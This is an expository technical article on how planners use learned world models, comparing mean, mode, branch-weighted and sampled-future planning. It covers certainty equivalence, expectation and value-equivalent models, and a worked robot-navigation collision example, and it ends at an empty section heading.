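# Planning with learned world models: the most likely future or many sampled futures

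## World models, planning and uncertain futures

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change when an agent acts in it. Robots, game-playing programs and driving systems use world models to compare actions before committing to one. The predictions are seldom certain, and the same action from the same starting point may lead to one of several outcomes. The planner, the part of the system that chooses actions, can take one representative future, such as the most likely one, and plan as if it were certain. Or it can draw many possible futures at random and weigh them, which takes more computation but avoids relying on a single future that can lead to the wrong action.

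In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) list three properties that separate a world model from an ordinary forecaster. A world model predicts what follows from a particular action, so it can be used to compare a left turn with a right one. It accepts its own output as its next input, so it can produce trajectories of any length. Finally, a later step uses its predictions to make a decision.

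Most current systems do not predict images pixel by pixel. An encoder first compresses each observation into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that should keep what matters for prediction and drop much of the rest. In an early neural world model, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reduced images of 64 by 64 pixels to 32 numbers. A dynamics model then predicts the next latent state. Written as a formula, it is a conditional distribution,

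p(z′ | z, a),

which gives the probability of each possible next latent state z′, given the current latent state z and the action a. This is the *predictive distribution*. Applying it step after step produces a *rollout*, one simulated trajectory.

Some world models output a single prediction instead of a distribution. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of robot world models from Meta that predict one next latent state for each action. The largest has 8 billion parameters, a record for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict latent states and never reconstruct the image. Training penalises the absolute error of each predicted number, which pushes the output towards the median of the possible values, whereas the more common squared error pushes it towards their mean. With either loss, the model cannot represent two quite different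 possible outcomes. Planning with a single future is thus current practice at the largest scale, and robots that plan this way can grasp, lift and place objects.

### The planning loop

The usual way to choose actions with a world model is *model predictive control* (MPC). The planner proposes many candidate sequences of actions and uses the world model to predict where each would lead. It scores each predicted trajectory, for example by its distance from a goal or with a penalty for collisions. Then it executes only the first action of the best-scoring sequence, observes the new state and starts again. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues used this loop in PlaNet, an agent that learns from camera images (*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, 2019). Other systems execute a short block of actions before replanning, as in *Progress-JEPA* (2026).

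There are too many action sequences to try them all, and most random guesses are wasted. The *cross-entropy method* narrows the guesses in rounds. It starts from a broad bell curve over action sequences, draws a batch of candidates, scores them with the world model, keeps the few best (the elites) and fits a new bell curve to those. After several rounds, the curve concentrates on good sequences. In one setting, *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) uses 300 candidates per round, 10 elites and 15 rounds, so it scores 4,500 candidates for each choice of action. For a navigation task, it uses only 120 candidates and one round.

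The cross-entropy method samples *actions*. A planner can use it and still predict a single future for each candidate action, as RoboJEPA's planner does. Sampling *futures* means drawing several outcomes for the same candidate, and the choice between one future and many concerns only this kind of sampling.

### Why the future branches

A small wheeled robot driving towards a pillar may end up to its left on some runs and to its right on others, even when its camera shows the same scene and its motors receive the same command. *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) starts from a similar example and names three causes: hidden intent, noise in the interaction, and variables the robot does not observe. For example, a person walking the other way may already have decided which side to take, the wheels may slip at random, or the floor may tilt too slightly for the camera to detect.

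When an agent cannot observe the full state, the standard approach in control theory is to use a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the possible states given everything observed so far. An optimal controller needs no other information. In a latent world model, the latent state stands in for the belief state. According to *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026), this substitution loses nothing if the distribution of future costs depends on the history only through the latent state. If the encoder drops relevant information, outcomes that depend on it appear random.

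Predictions can be uncertain because of chance or because of ignorance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) defines *aleatoric* uncertainty as randomness inherent in the system, such as the slipping wheels, and *epistemic* uncertainty as uncertainty about the system's dynamics due to insufficient data. Where the line falls depends on what the model includes. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which normally counts as chance but is more predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state. Similarly, the tilted floor looks like chance to a robot with only a camera, but a robot with a level sensor can measure the tilt.

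Many authors go further and define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition conflicts with the field's standard measure. The proof uses a hidden fact that affects outcomes only in a situation absent from the training data. For the robot, suppose every training run took place on a dry floor, and a wet floor would always send it to one particular side, but nobody knows which. A single wet run would reveal the side, but no number of further dry runs would.

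A planner that minimises average cost can treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike for a single step, because the average depends only on the overall probabilities. The difference matters over several steps, because wheel slip varies randomly from step to step while an unknown property of the floor stays the same.

### Four ways to use one prediction

Suppose we measure the robot's position in metres from the centre line, with left negative, and the pillar spans −0.5 to +0.5. If the robot drives on, it ends up near −1 with probability 0.6 and near +1 with probability 0.4. On either side, its exact position varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. The predictive distribution is *multimodal* because it has two separate peaks, and each of the two futures, passing left or passing right, is a *branch*.

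A *mixture density network* is a neural network that can represent such a distribution by outputting several Gaussians (bell curves), each with its own centre, spread and weight. A single Gaussian is not enough, because one that matches the overall mean (−0.2) and variance (0.97) puts about 38% of its probability inside the pillar, where the robot practically never goes.

This matters more when the branches are farther apart. In *MDN-VJEPA*, Huang compared a mixture network with a single-Gaussian network of equal size on a two-dimensional problem with a known answer. The measure was energy distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With well-separated branches, the mixture scored 0.002 and the single Gaussian 0.191. When the branches nearly overlapped, the single Gaussian did as well or slightly better.

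In the robot example, 0.96 of the total variance of 0.97 comes from the distance between the branches and 0.01 from the spread inside them. Both parts describe what one learned model predicts, and Huang warns against reading them as epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty about the model itself has to be handled separately, for instance by training an ensemble of models.

A planner can use this distribution in four ways. We can compare them by assigning a penalty of 10 to hitting the pillar, 3 to passing on the right (the way to the goal is longer from there) and 0 to passing on the left.

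| What the planner uses | Predicted result of driving on | Cost of driving on |
|---|---|---|
| Mean: the probability-weighted average outcome | −0.2, inside the pillar | 10 |
| Mode: the single most probable outcome | −1, left of the pillar | 0 |
| Branches, each with its weight | −1 (weight 0.6) and +1 (weight 0.4) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |
| 100 random samples | about 60 positions on the left, 40 on the right | about 1.2, with a standard error of 0.15 |

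The true average cost is 1.2. The mean is an outcome that cannot occur, and using it adds the cost of a collision that never happens. The mode leaves out the right-hand passage. The weighted branches give the correct figure because the cost in this example is the same anywhere on one side. If the cost changed with the robot's exact distance from the pillar, the branches would miss the spread inside each one. Samples would capture that spread, with some random error.

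For a continuous quantity, the mode, also known as the *MAP prediction* (for maximum a posteriori), is the point of highest probability density. That point can lie outside the most likely branch. If the left branch had a standard deviation of 0.3, its peak would be half as high as the right one's, and the mode would move to +1 even though the robot would still go left 60% of the time. This cannot happen with a single Gaussian, because its mean and mode coincide.

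A branch is a whole trajectory. A model that picks left or right separately at each moment can get the odds right every time and still predict a robot that flickers from side to side. Huang showed this with synthetic video clips in which an object could turn up, turn down or go straight. When the model chose among the three futures independently at each frame, 99.6% of its sampled trajectories switched between futures at least once, compared with none when it made a single choice for the whole trajectory.

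### What "posterior sampling" refers to

*Posterior sampling* sometimes means drawing futures from the predictive distribution, but in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from trial and reward, it usually refers to the method in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013). The agent keeps a belief over entire models of the environment. At the start of each episode it draws one model from that belief, works out the best policy for it by averaging over chance outcomes within the model, and follows that policy until the episode ends. The method remains under study, for example in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

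The word "posterior" also has other uses. In PlaNet, it refers to the distribution over the current hidden state, inferred from past images and actions. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (Honda, 2025) treats planning as inference, so its posterior is a distribution over good plans. That posterior can also have a left peak and a right peak, because there can be two good ways around an obstacle even for a robot that goes exactly where its controller steers it. The planner can choose between those peaks, whereas the branches of a predictive distribution are outcomes it cannot choose. From here on, "posterior sampling" means only drawing futures from the predictive distribution.

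### The objective and the shortcut

Suppose the planner looks H steps ahead from the current latent state z₀, and let c(Z, a) be the cost of reaching state Z by action a. For a candidate sequence of actions a₁, …, a_H, the quantity to minimise is

J(a₁, …, a_H) = E[ c(Z₁, a₁) + c(Z₂, a₂) + … + c(Z_H, a_H) ].

Z₁ follows the distribution p(· | z₀, a₁), Z₂ follows p(· | Z₁, a₂), and so on through the last step. Capital letters mark random quantities, and E is the average over all rollouts. The objective is *risk-neutral*, so two plans with the same average cost count as equally good even if one occasionally ends in disaster. Risk-sensitive criteria, such as the average over the worst outcomes (CVaR), also account for the spread of outcomes.

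Sampling estimates J directly by drawing M rollouts for each candidate and averaging their costs. Planning on a point uses one rollout per candidate and replaces every random state with a single predicted state. The planner takes ẑ₁ as the mean or mode of p(· | z₀, a₁), feeds ẑ₁ back into the model to get ẑ₂, and so on, then adds up the costs along this trajectory. If Z is the whole random trajectory and C(Z) is its total cost, the planner uses C(point), the cost of the predicted trajectory, in place of E[C(Z)].

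The two quantities generally differ unless the cost is a linear function of the state, as in the table, which gave 10 and 0 when the true value was 1.2. Over several steps, nonlinear dynamics add a second error, because feeding each mean back into the model produces a trajectory that differs from the average of the possible trajectories.

A planner can estimate a cost wrongly and still choose the right action. Suppose the robot can also wait, at a guaranteed cost of 2. Driving on is better, since its true average cost is 1.2. A planner that uses the mode estimates the cost of driving at 0 and correctly drives, while one that uses the mean estimates it at 10 and wrongly waits. If waiting costs 1 instead, it becomes the better choice. The planner that uses the mode still drives, which is now wrong. The one that uses the mean still waits, which is now right, but only because it predicts a collision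 that could not have happened.

The error from planning with a point prediction affects the choice of action only if it varies between actions. The gap for an action is E[C(Z)] − C(point). If the gap is the same for every action, as happens with quadratic costs and noise that the actions do not influence, both measures rank the actions in the same order. If action a has a lower C(point) than action b, then b has the lower expected cost exactly when the gap for a exceeds the gap for b by more than the difference in C(point). With the mode as the point prediction, driving has a gap of 1.2 and waiting has none, which is enough to reverse a difference of 1 in favor of driving but not a difference of 2. The choice between planning with one future and with many therefore depends on which models, costs and candidate actions make C(point) and E[C(Z)] rank different actions first.

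## When planning on one predicted future gives the right action

A planner can treat the mean of the predictive distribution as certain and still choose the best action if the action does not change the spread of outcomes and the cost is quadratic, meaning that it grows with the square of the distance from a target. This property is called *certainty equivalence*.

### Quadratic cost and the mean

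Take a single uncertain number Z, such as a robot's position, with a target g and a cost of (Z − g)². Let μ be the mean of Z and let ε = Z − μ be the deviation from it. Then

(Z − g)² = (μ − g)² + 2(μ − g)ε + ε².

The average of ε is zero, so the middle term vanishes when we take the average over outcomes. The average of ε² is the variance σ², which leaves

E[(Z − g)²] = (μ − g)² + σ².

The first term is the cost at the mean. If σ² is the same for every action, it adds the same amount to each action's cost and doesn't affect the choice.

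The same steps work for a latent state made of many numbers. The cost becomes (Z − z*)ᵀQ(Z − z*), where z* is the target state and Q is a matrix of weights that never makes the cost negative. With Σ as the covariance matrix of Z,

E[(Z − z*)ᵀQ(Z − z*)] = (μ − z*)ᵀQ(μ − z*) + tr(QΣ).

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If Q weights all the numbers equally, tr(QΣ) is proportional to the sum of their variances.

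In *VJEPA* (January 2026), Huang states this result for a latent world model that predicts a Gaussian. His Theorem 3 covers a single step and makes three assumptions:

- The next latent state follows a Gaussian with mean μ(z, u), where z is the current latent state and u is the action.
- The covariance Σ of that Gaussian does not depend on the action.
- The cost is (Z − z*)ᵀQ(Z − z*) + r(u), where r(u) can be any function of the action, such as the energy it uses.

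Under these assumptions, the action with the lowest expected cost also has the lowest cost at the mean. A Gaussian peaks at its mean, so the same action has the lowest cost at the mode.

Only the claim about the mode requires a Gaussian distribution. The derivation above used only the mean and covariance, so planning on the mean is also exact for skewed or multimodal distributions with finite variance. Huang's remark after the proof is therefore too broad in listing multimodal predictions among the cases where a single point typically cannot replace the expected cost. The mean can replace it when the cost is quadratic and the action does not affect the spread.

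The assumption about Σ is also slightly stronger than necessary. Only tr(QΣ) has to be the same for every action, so the variance of a latent number with zero weight in Q can differ between actions.

### Where the mode goes wrong

Suppose an action u moves an object to position u with probability 0.6 and to u + 10 with probability 0.4. The target is position 0, and the cost is the squared distance from it. The mean outcome is u + 4 and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 10² = 24 for every u, so the expected cost is (u + 4)² + 24.

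A planner that uses the mean chooses u = −4. The object lands at −4 or +6, never on the target, and the average cost is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 36 = 24. A planner that uses the mode chooses u = 0. It hits the target 60% of the time and misses by 10 otherwise, for an average cost of 0.4 × 100 = 40. Planning on the mean gives the best action here, even though the mean is an impossible outcome.

The difference of 16 is the square of the distance between the mode and the mean. More generally, if the planner can put the outcome anywhere and actions have no cost of their own, planning on a point that always lies a distance d from the mean gives an expected cost d² above the minimum. The mode is a safe substitute for the mean when d is zero, as it is for a Gaussian or any other symmetric distribution with a single peak.

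The same reasoning applies to models that predict something close to the median, such as RoboJEPA. In this example the median is u, so with a squared cost the planner would choose u = 0, which has a cost of 40.

### Actions that change the spread

Suppose one action leads to an outcome with mean 1 and variance 0, and another to an outcome with mean 0 and variance 4. The target is again 0. The costs at the mean outcomes are 1 and 0, so a planner that uses the mean picks the uncertain action. But the true expected costs are 1 and 4. For example, if the uncertain action leads to −2 or +2 with equal probability, its cost is 4 every time.

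Huang's own model can run into this problem. The VJEPA predictor outputs a covariance that can vary with the latent state and the action, and he notes that Theorem 3 does not allow this. So in general, the theorem covers only a restricted version of the model the paper proposes.

For a single step with a quadratic cost, a planner can compute the exact expected cost without sampling by adding tr(QΣ(u)) to the cost at the mean, where Q is the cost's weight matrix and Σ(u) is the covariance of the next state under action u. If the predicted distribution is a mixture, Σ(u) must include the spread between the branch means as well as the spread within each branch.

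### Costs that are not quadratic

If the cost is not quadratic, a constant variance no longer guarantees that planning on the mean gives the right action. For a smooth cost c and a small spread, the gap between the expected cost and the cost at the mean is roughly ½c″(μ)σ², where c″ is the curvature of the cost. Unless the cost is quadratic, its curvature varies from place to place, so the gap depends on where the action puts the mean.

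The example with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 shows how much the choice of cost function matters. Every row below uses the same distribution, which has a variance of 24.

| Cost | Planning on the mean (u = −4) | Planning on the mode (u = 0) | Best action and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the target | 24 | 40 | u = −4, cost 24 |
| Absolute distance from the target | 4.8 | 4 | u = 0, cost 4 |
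| 1 if more than 1 away, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.4 | u = 0, cost 0.4 |
| 1 if more than 5 away, otherwise 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | u = −5, cost 0 |

With a narrow tolerance, the planner does best by aiming the more likely outcome at the target, so planning on the mode gives the right action. With a tolerance of 5, the best action puts the two outcomes at −5 and +5, where both are just close enough. Planning on either the mean or the mode misses this action.

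The quadratic case also doesn't cover limits on risk. In *MDN-VJEPA*, Huang points out that two action sequences can have similar mean predictions but very different probabilities of failure, because an unlikely branch that ends in a collision barely changes the mean. If the cost is the exponential of a quadratic, a standard way to penalise risk, the size of the noise affects the best action even in a linear system.

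Some planners for learned models rely on certainty equivalence as an approximation. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Latent-Space Collocation* (Rybkin, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) introduced LatCo, a planner that optimises a sequence of latent states together with the actions that connect them. The basic version replaces the model's Gaussian prediction with its mean, which the paper justifies by certainty equivalence. This version did well on simulated robot tasks such as pressing a button or closing a drawer, and a version that tracks the mean and variance of each state did about equally well on them.

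The two versions behaved differently on a task designed to involve chance. The agent could go to one goal for a certain reward of 1, or to another for a reward of 20 with probability 0.65 and −40 with probability 0.35. The gamble is worth 0.65 × 20 − 0.35 × 40 = −1 on average, so the certain reward is better. The version that plans on the mean visited both goals about equally often. According to Rybkin and colleagues, the reward it predicts for the gamble can be too high or too low, depending on how the latent space is arranged. The version that tracks the variance learned to prefer the certain reward.

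### Several steps

Huang's multi-step corollary extends Theorem 3 to a sequence of H actions, and its assumptions are as follows:

- At each step, the next latent state follows a Gaussian with mean μ(Z, u) and a covariance that does not depend on the actions.
- Each step's cost is quadratic in the next latent state, plus any function of the action.
- The covariance of the state itself, which accumulates noise from all the earlier steps, does not depend on the actions either.

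The corollary then allows the planner to ignore the noise. The planner rolls the mean forward as z̄ₖ₊₁ = μ(z̄ₖ, uₖ) and chooses the action sequence whose single predicted trajectory has the lowest total cost.

The proof needs a further assumption because it uses the true average state at each step, whereas the planner gets its states by feeding each mean back into the model. The two agree if μ is *affine* in the state, meaning it is a matrix times the state plus a term for the action. Otherwise, they can differ even when all the listed assumptions hold.

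For example, suppose the state has two parts, a disturbance x and a position y. The disturbance starts at 0 and changes at each step by random noise with variance 1, whatever the robot does. The next position is x² + u, plus a little noise. After one step, x² has an average of 1, so the average position after the second action u is u + 1. The planner's trajectory keeps x at 0 and predicts a position of u. With a target of 0, the planner chooses u = 0, although the best action is u = −1.

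Nonlinear dynamics usually make the spread depend on the actions as well. Suppose a robot's first action u, either 0 or 1, moves it to u + 1 or u − 1 with equal probability, and the second step squares its position. The target is 1.

- With u = 0, the robot reaches −1 or +1 and always ends at 1, for a true cost of 0. The trajectory of means goes from 0 to 0, so the planner predicts a cost of 1.
- With u = 1, the robot reaches 0 or 2 and ends at 0 or 4, for a true average cost of (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The trajectory of means goes from 1 to 1, so the planner predicts a cost of 0.

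The planner chooses u = 1, the worse action, even though the noise is the same for both actions and the cost is quadratic.

### Linear systems and the origins of the idea

The economists Herbert Simon and Henri Theil established certainty equivalence in the 1950s for planning over several periods with quadratic objectives. In control theory, it is part of *linear-quadratic control*, where the next state is Ax + Bu + w for state x, action u, fixed matrices A and B, and random noise w with mean zero and covariance W.

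The proof works backwards from the end. Suppose the expected future cost from any later state x is xᵀPx plus a constant, for some matrix P. If we take action u now, the expected future cost is

(Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu) + tr(PW) + constant.

This is the same formula as before, and tr(PW) does not depend on u. The best action is a fixed matrix times the current state, u = Kx, and the resulting cost is again quadratic in x, so the same argument applies to the previous step. This result is stronger than the corollary because it covers a rule that reacts to each new state, not only action sequences fixed in advance.

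In the simplest case, the next state is x + u + w, where x is the current state, u is the action and w is noise. The cost per step is x² + u². The best rule is u = −0.618x however large the noise is. Noise still raises the average cost per step, which is 1.618 times the noise variance.

All this assumes that the planner knows A and B. In practice it has to estimate them, and people also use the term "certainty equivalence" for treating the estimates as exact. That policy ignores epistemic uncertainty, so it is generally not optimal. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) show in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that if the errors in A and B are at most ε, and ε is small enough, the extra cost is at most a constant times ε². The known bound for an earlier controller, which was designed to be robust to model errors, grows in proportion to ε.

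The error in the estimates typically shrinks as 1/√N with N data points, so the bound on the extra cost, which depends on the squared error, shrinks as 1/N. In the example above, the true value of A is 1. Estimating it as 1.1 changes the rule to u = −0.703x and raises the average cost by 1.3%. Estimating it as 1.2 raises the cost by 5.2%, about four times as much for twice the error. These increases are small because the cost is nearly flat around the best rule.

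The guarantee does not hold for large errors. If we estimated A as 0, the planner would predict that the state returns to zero on its own and would always choose u = 0. The real state would then drift without limit, and the cost would grow with it. Mania and colleagues note that their guarantee requires much more accurate estimates than the cautious controller's does. When the model's errors are moderate, it is better to allow for them.

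### Costs that are linear in the features

Planning on the mean is also exact, whatever the noise, if the planner values each state with a linear function of its *features*, the list of numbers φ that describes it. Wan, Abbas and colleagues (2019) studied this case in *Planning with Expectation Models* for reinforcement learning, where an agent maximises reward instead of minimising cost. An *expectation model* predicts only the average next features, x̂(φ, a), and the average reward, r̂(φ, a), for each action a.

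The *value* of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. Suppose the value is linear in the features, so that v(φ) = φᵀw for some list of weights w. If φ′ is the next feature vector and R is the reward, then

E[R + γv(φ′)] = E[R] + γE[φ′]ᵀw = r̂(φ, a) + γx̂(φ, a)ᵀw.

The two sides are equal, even though the left side uses the whole distribution and the right side uses only averages. The calculation does not assume that the distribution is Gaussian, has one peak or has constant variance. If the value function is not linear, the two sides will usually differ.

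Whether this works depends on the features. In the example of the robot and the pillar, suppose three features are 1 if the robot passes on the left, passes on the right or hits the pillar, respectively, and 0 otherwise, with costs of 0, 3 and 10. The average features after driving on are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the predicted cost is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is correct. Using the average position gave a cost of 10.

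Wan and colleagues argue that linearity is not a severe restriction, because the features can be complicated, learned functions of the state. An expectation model is also much smaller than a model of the full distribution. With 1,000 features, the mean has 1,000 numbers and the covariance matrix has a million.

However, the model that predicts the average features must often be nonlinear, even though the value function is linear. In a small problem with two states and one feature, learning the weight w for a given policy from real data gave 8.89, while learning it from the best possible linear model gave 0.953. The best nonlinear expectation model provably gives the same answer as real data if the agent plans from the states it actually visits.

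#### State values and action values

Wan and colleagues' result is about evaluating a fixed policy. Kudashkina, Wan and colleagues (2021) asked in *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* whether expectation models also work when the agent is trying to find a better policy. They found that this depends on which values the agent learns.

If the agent learns the value of each state, planning with an expectation model remains exact. The agent computes r̂(φ, a) + γx̂(φ, a)ᵀw for each action and chooses the action with the highest result. The average over outcomes is taken before the maximum over actions, so linearity still applies.

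If the agent instead learns a separate value for each action in each state, it must find the best next action for every possible next state and then average the results. An expectation model averages the next states first and then picks one action for that average. Their counterexample starts with an action that leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. In state 2, action A gives a reward of 0 and action B gives −5. In state 3, the rewards are reversed. An agent that sees which state it has reached can always get 0. In the average of the two states, both actions are worth −2.5, so the model undervalues the starting action by 2.5, and a safe alternative worth −1 would wrongly look better. State values avoid this problem because states 2 and 3 each already have a value of 0 before the averaging.

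Kudashkina and colleagues also tested this in a corridor of nine cells where a third of the moves went in the wrong direction. With action values, an agent that planned with the true model reached the best performance, but one that planned with an expectation model did not. In another version, the goal switched ends every 500 episodes and a tenth of the moves went in the wrong direction. An agent that used an expectation model with state values recovered fastest from each switch.

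The exact result holds when the planner predicts one step and then applies the value function. Kudashkina and colleagues do not recommend feeding the average features back into the model to predict further steps, because those features may not correspond to any real state. Planning many steps ahead therefore loses the guarantee unless the model is itself linear in the features.

Robot planners that use latent world models often define cost as the squared distance between the predicted latent state Z and a goal state z*. If the encoder scales every latent state to length 1, this cost equals 2 − 2z*ᵀZ, which is linear in Z. The expected cost is then exactly 2 − 2z*ᵀμ, where μ is the mean of Z. This holds for any distribution, even if the action changes the variance. The planner has to use this formula rather than the squared distance from μ to z*, which gives a different answer because the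 average of several vectors of length 1 is usually shorter than 1.

### Models that are right only about values

Both routes make a simplified prediction good enough for a particular kind of cost. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) generalized this idea in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their definition uses a set of policies and a set of value functions, which assign a value to each state. For a policy and a value function, the *Bellman update* is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for those sets if they give the same Bellman update for every policy and value function in them. For example, the expectation model is value equivalent to the full distribution for all linear value functions.

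A value-equivalent model can predict states that never occur. In the robot example, a model could predict that driving on leads to a made-up latent state with a cost of 1.2. A planner that only compares average costs would choose correctly with it. But if the cost of passing on the right rose from 3 to 8, the true average would rise to 3.2, while the model would still predict 1.2. A model with the two branches and their probabilities would still give the correct average.

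Models are usually trained to make the observed transitions as probable as possible. Grimm and colleagues proved that this can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one is available, because the training spreads the model's limited capacity over everything in the environment. In their experiments on small navigation and control problems, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies, especially when capacity was low.

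Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) proved in *Proper Value Equivalence* that the best policy in a learned model is also the best policy in the real environment if the model gives the correct value of every deterministic policy, meaning every rule that picks one action in each state. The model can be wrong about anything that does not affect these values, such as the background of an image. The guarantee can fail if the model gets the value of even one deterministic policy wrong, because that policy might be the only optimal one.

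A single predicted future is not always enough. In the example with states 2 and 3, the value of the starting action depends on what the policy does in both states. A model that always predicts state 2 gives a value that depends only on what the policy does there. Changing the predicted reward cannot fix this, so no model that predicts just one of those states gives the correct value for all the policies.

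MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is a well-known system of this kind. Its model predicts a single next latent state. The model learns from rewards, values and the program's choice of moves, without reconstructing what the program sees. Grimm and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, training MuZero minimises an upper bound on the error in these policy values.

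Trained models can still fall well short of value equivalence. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, all with deterministic dynamics. The models predicted rewards accurately over short horizons, but their errors grew with the number of steps, even for the policy that had collected the training data. The errors were larger for action sequences that this policy rarely chose.

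He and colleagues then let the agents search with the learned model, without the learned policy to suggest promising moves. This search failed completely on one of the control tasks and on Breakout, although the same search worked with the true model. Results improved when the learned policy guided the search, partly because the policy kept the search close to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

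## How one predicted future misleads a planner when outcomes branch

When the same action can lead to clearly different outcomes, a planner that considers only one of them can choose an action that usually fails. In *MDN-VJEPA*, Huang measured this with a simulated robot that has to get past an obstacle. The robot hit the obstacle in 55.6% of runs when the planner used only the model's mean prediction, and in 0.25% when the planner used the whole predictive distribution of the same trained model.

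### The navigation experiment

The robot is a point that moves from x = 0 to x = 1 in 12 steps. The obstacle is a disc of radius 0.18 centred at x = 0.5 and height 0. The robot's start height, Y₀, varies between runs with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.04.

The planner chooses a single number u between −0.55 and 0.55, which bends the whole path upwards or downwards. Chance then bends the path by a further 0.24, either up or down. Halfway along, the robot is therefore near height Y₀ + u + 0.24 or Y₀ + u − 0.24, and on either branch it returns to its start height by the end. The probability of the upper branch is

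1 / (1 + exp(1.4u − 0.8Y₀)),

so steering upwards makes the lower branch more likely. Small random errors also shift the position at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.018 vertically and 0.004 horizontally. A run counts as a collision if any of the 12 positions lies inside the disc.

A run's score is the length of the path, plus 8 if the robot collides. Each planner compares 41 candidate values of u and picks the one with the lowest predicted score. It chooses once, before the robot moves, and cannot correct the path later.

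Huang repeated the experiment with five random seeds, using 8,000 new training trajectories each time. The main model is a mixture density network with two components, each describing a whole 12-step trajectory. For each seed, the planners chose actions for 160 new start positions, and Huang simulated each chosen action 768 times. Planners using learned models had no access to the simulator while choosing actions.

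| Planner | Collisions | Path length | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model, mean path only | 55.6% | 1.197 | 5.65 |
| Model that outputs a single path | 55.9% | 1.196 | 5.67 |
| Mixture model, average cost over samples | 0.25% | 1.163 | 1.18 |
| Mixture model, collision probability limited to 5% | 0.95% | 1.163 | 1.24 |
| Mixture model, CVaR (average over the worst 10% of outcomes) | 0.16% | 1.167 | 1.18 |
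| Single-Gaussian model, average cost over samples | 0.00% | 1.454 | 1.45 |
| Weighted branches with no spread around them | 6.0% | 1.162 | 1.64 |
| Simulator itself, average cost over samples | 0.18% | 1.162 | 1.18 |

The robot reached the goal area in every run, so the planners differ only in collisions and path length. The first and third rows use the same network. The model that outputs a single path is a separate network trained with squared error, so it also predicts the mean. Planning with it worked no better than planning on the mean of the mixture, so the problem is planning on the mean, whichever network produces it.

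### Working the mean planner's mistake by hand

The simulator is simple enough to show where the collisions come from. The numbers in this worked example are calculated from Huang's equations, not measured, on the assumption that the 41 candidates are evenly spaced, 0.0275 apart.

When the start height is 0 and u = 0, the two branches are equally likely and pass the disc-shaped obstacle at heights +0.24 and −0.24. Both clear it by 0.06, more than three standard deviations of the vertical noise, so only about one run in 2,000 collides. The average cost is about 1.17, almost all of it from path length.

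The mean of the two branches is a straight line through the centre of the disc. A planner that uses the mean therefore predicts a certain collision for u = 0, at a cost of 1 + 8 = 9. To avoid it, the planner has to push the mean path past the edge of the disc. The mean height at the halfway point is

u + 0.24 × (2p − 1),

where p is the probability of the upper branch. With u = 0.22, p is 0.424 and the mean height is 0.183, just outside the disc. This is the smallest upward action that works, so the planner chooses it (or its mirror image, −0.22) and expects a cost of about 1.08.

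In fact, u = 0.22 puts the lower branch at 0.22 − 0.24 = −0.02, almost through the centre of the obstacle, while the upper branch passes safely at 0.46. The lower branch has a probability of 0.576, so the robot collides in about 58% of runs, close to the 55.6% that Huang measured over many start heights. The true average cost is about 5.8. The planner has rejected the safest action because it predicted a collision that could not happen, and has chosen an action that is more likely than not to cause one.

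Raising the collision penalty does not help the mean planner. Huang repeated the comparison with penalties of 2, 4, 8 and 16. At every setting, the mean planner collided in about 56% of runs and the planner that used the full distribution collided in about 0.25%. The mean planner's predicted path at u = 0.22 does not touch the disc, so the penalty is multiplied by zero however large it is.

### A planner that uses the likeliest branch

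The most likely branch, unlike the mean, is a future that can happen. Huang did not test a planner that uses this branch, so the planner's behavior here is again calculated by hand from the same equations.

At a start height of 0, any positive u makes the lower branch the likelier one. The planner looks only at that branch, which passes the obstacle at height u − 0.24. Raising u from 0 flattens the branch and shortens the path, and the predicted path stays clear of the disc as long as u is below 0.06. The best candidate is u = 0.055, where the predicted path passes at −0.185. (Steering so far up that the lower branch passes above the obstacle would need u = 0.44, and that path is slightly longer.)

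This path clears the disc by 0.005, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.018. The robot also comes close to the disc one step before and one step after the halfway point. As a result, about 55% of runs on the lower branch collide. That branch occurs in 52% of runs, so the overall collision rate is about 29%.

| Planner, start height 0 | Chosen u | Cost it predicts | Collisions | True average cost |
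|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean path | 0.22 | 1.08 | 58% | 5.8 |
| Likeliest branch | 0.055 | 1.08 | 29% | 3.5 |
| Full distribution | 0 | 1.17 | 0.05% | 1.17 |

The planner that uses the most likely branch does better than the mean planner here partly by luck. It never checks the upper branch, which passes at 0.295 and happens to be safe. If a second obstacle stood at that height, nearly half of all runs would hit it, and the planner would still predict no collisions.

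Both single-future planners also pass very close to the disc, because they look for the shortest predicted path that avoids it, and that path runs along its edge. The model predicts how much the position varies, but neither planner uses this prediction.

### Planners that keep part of the distribution

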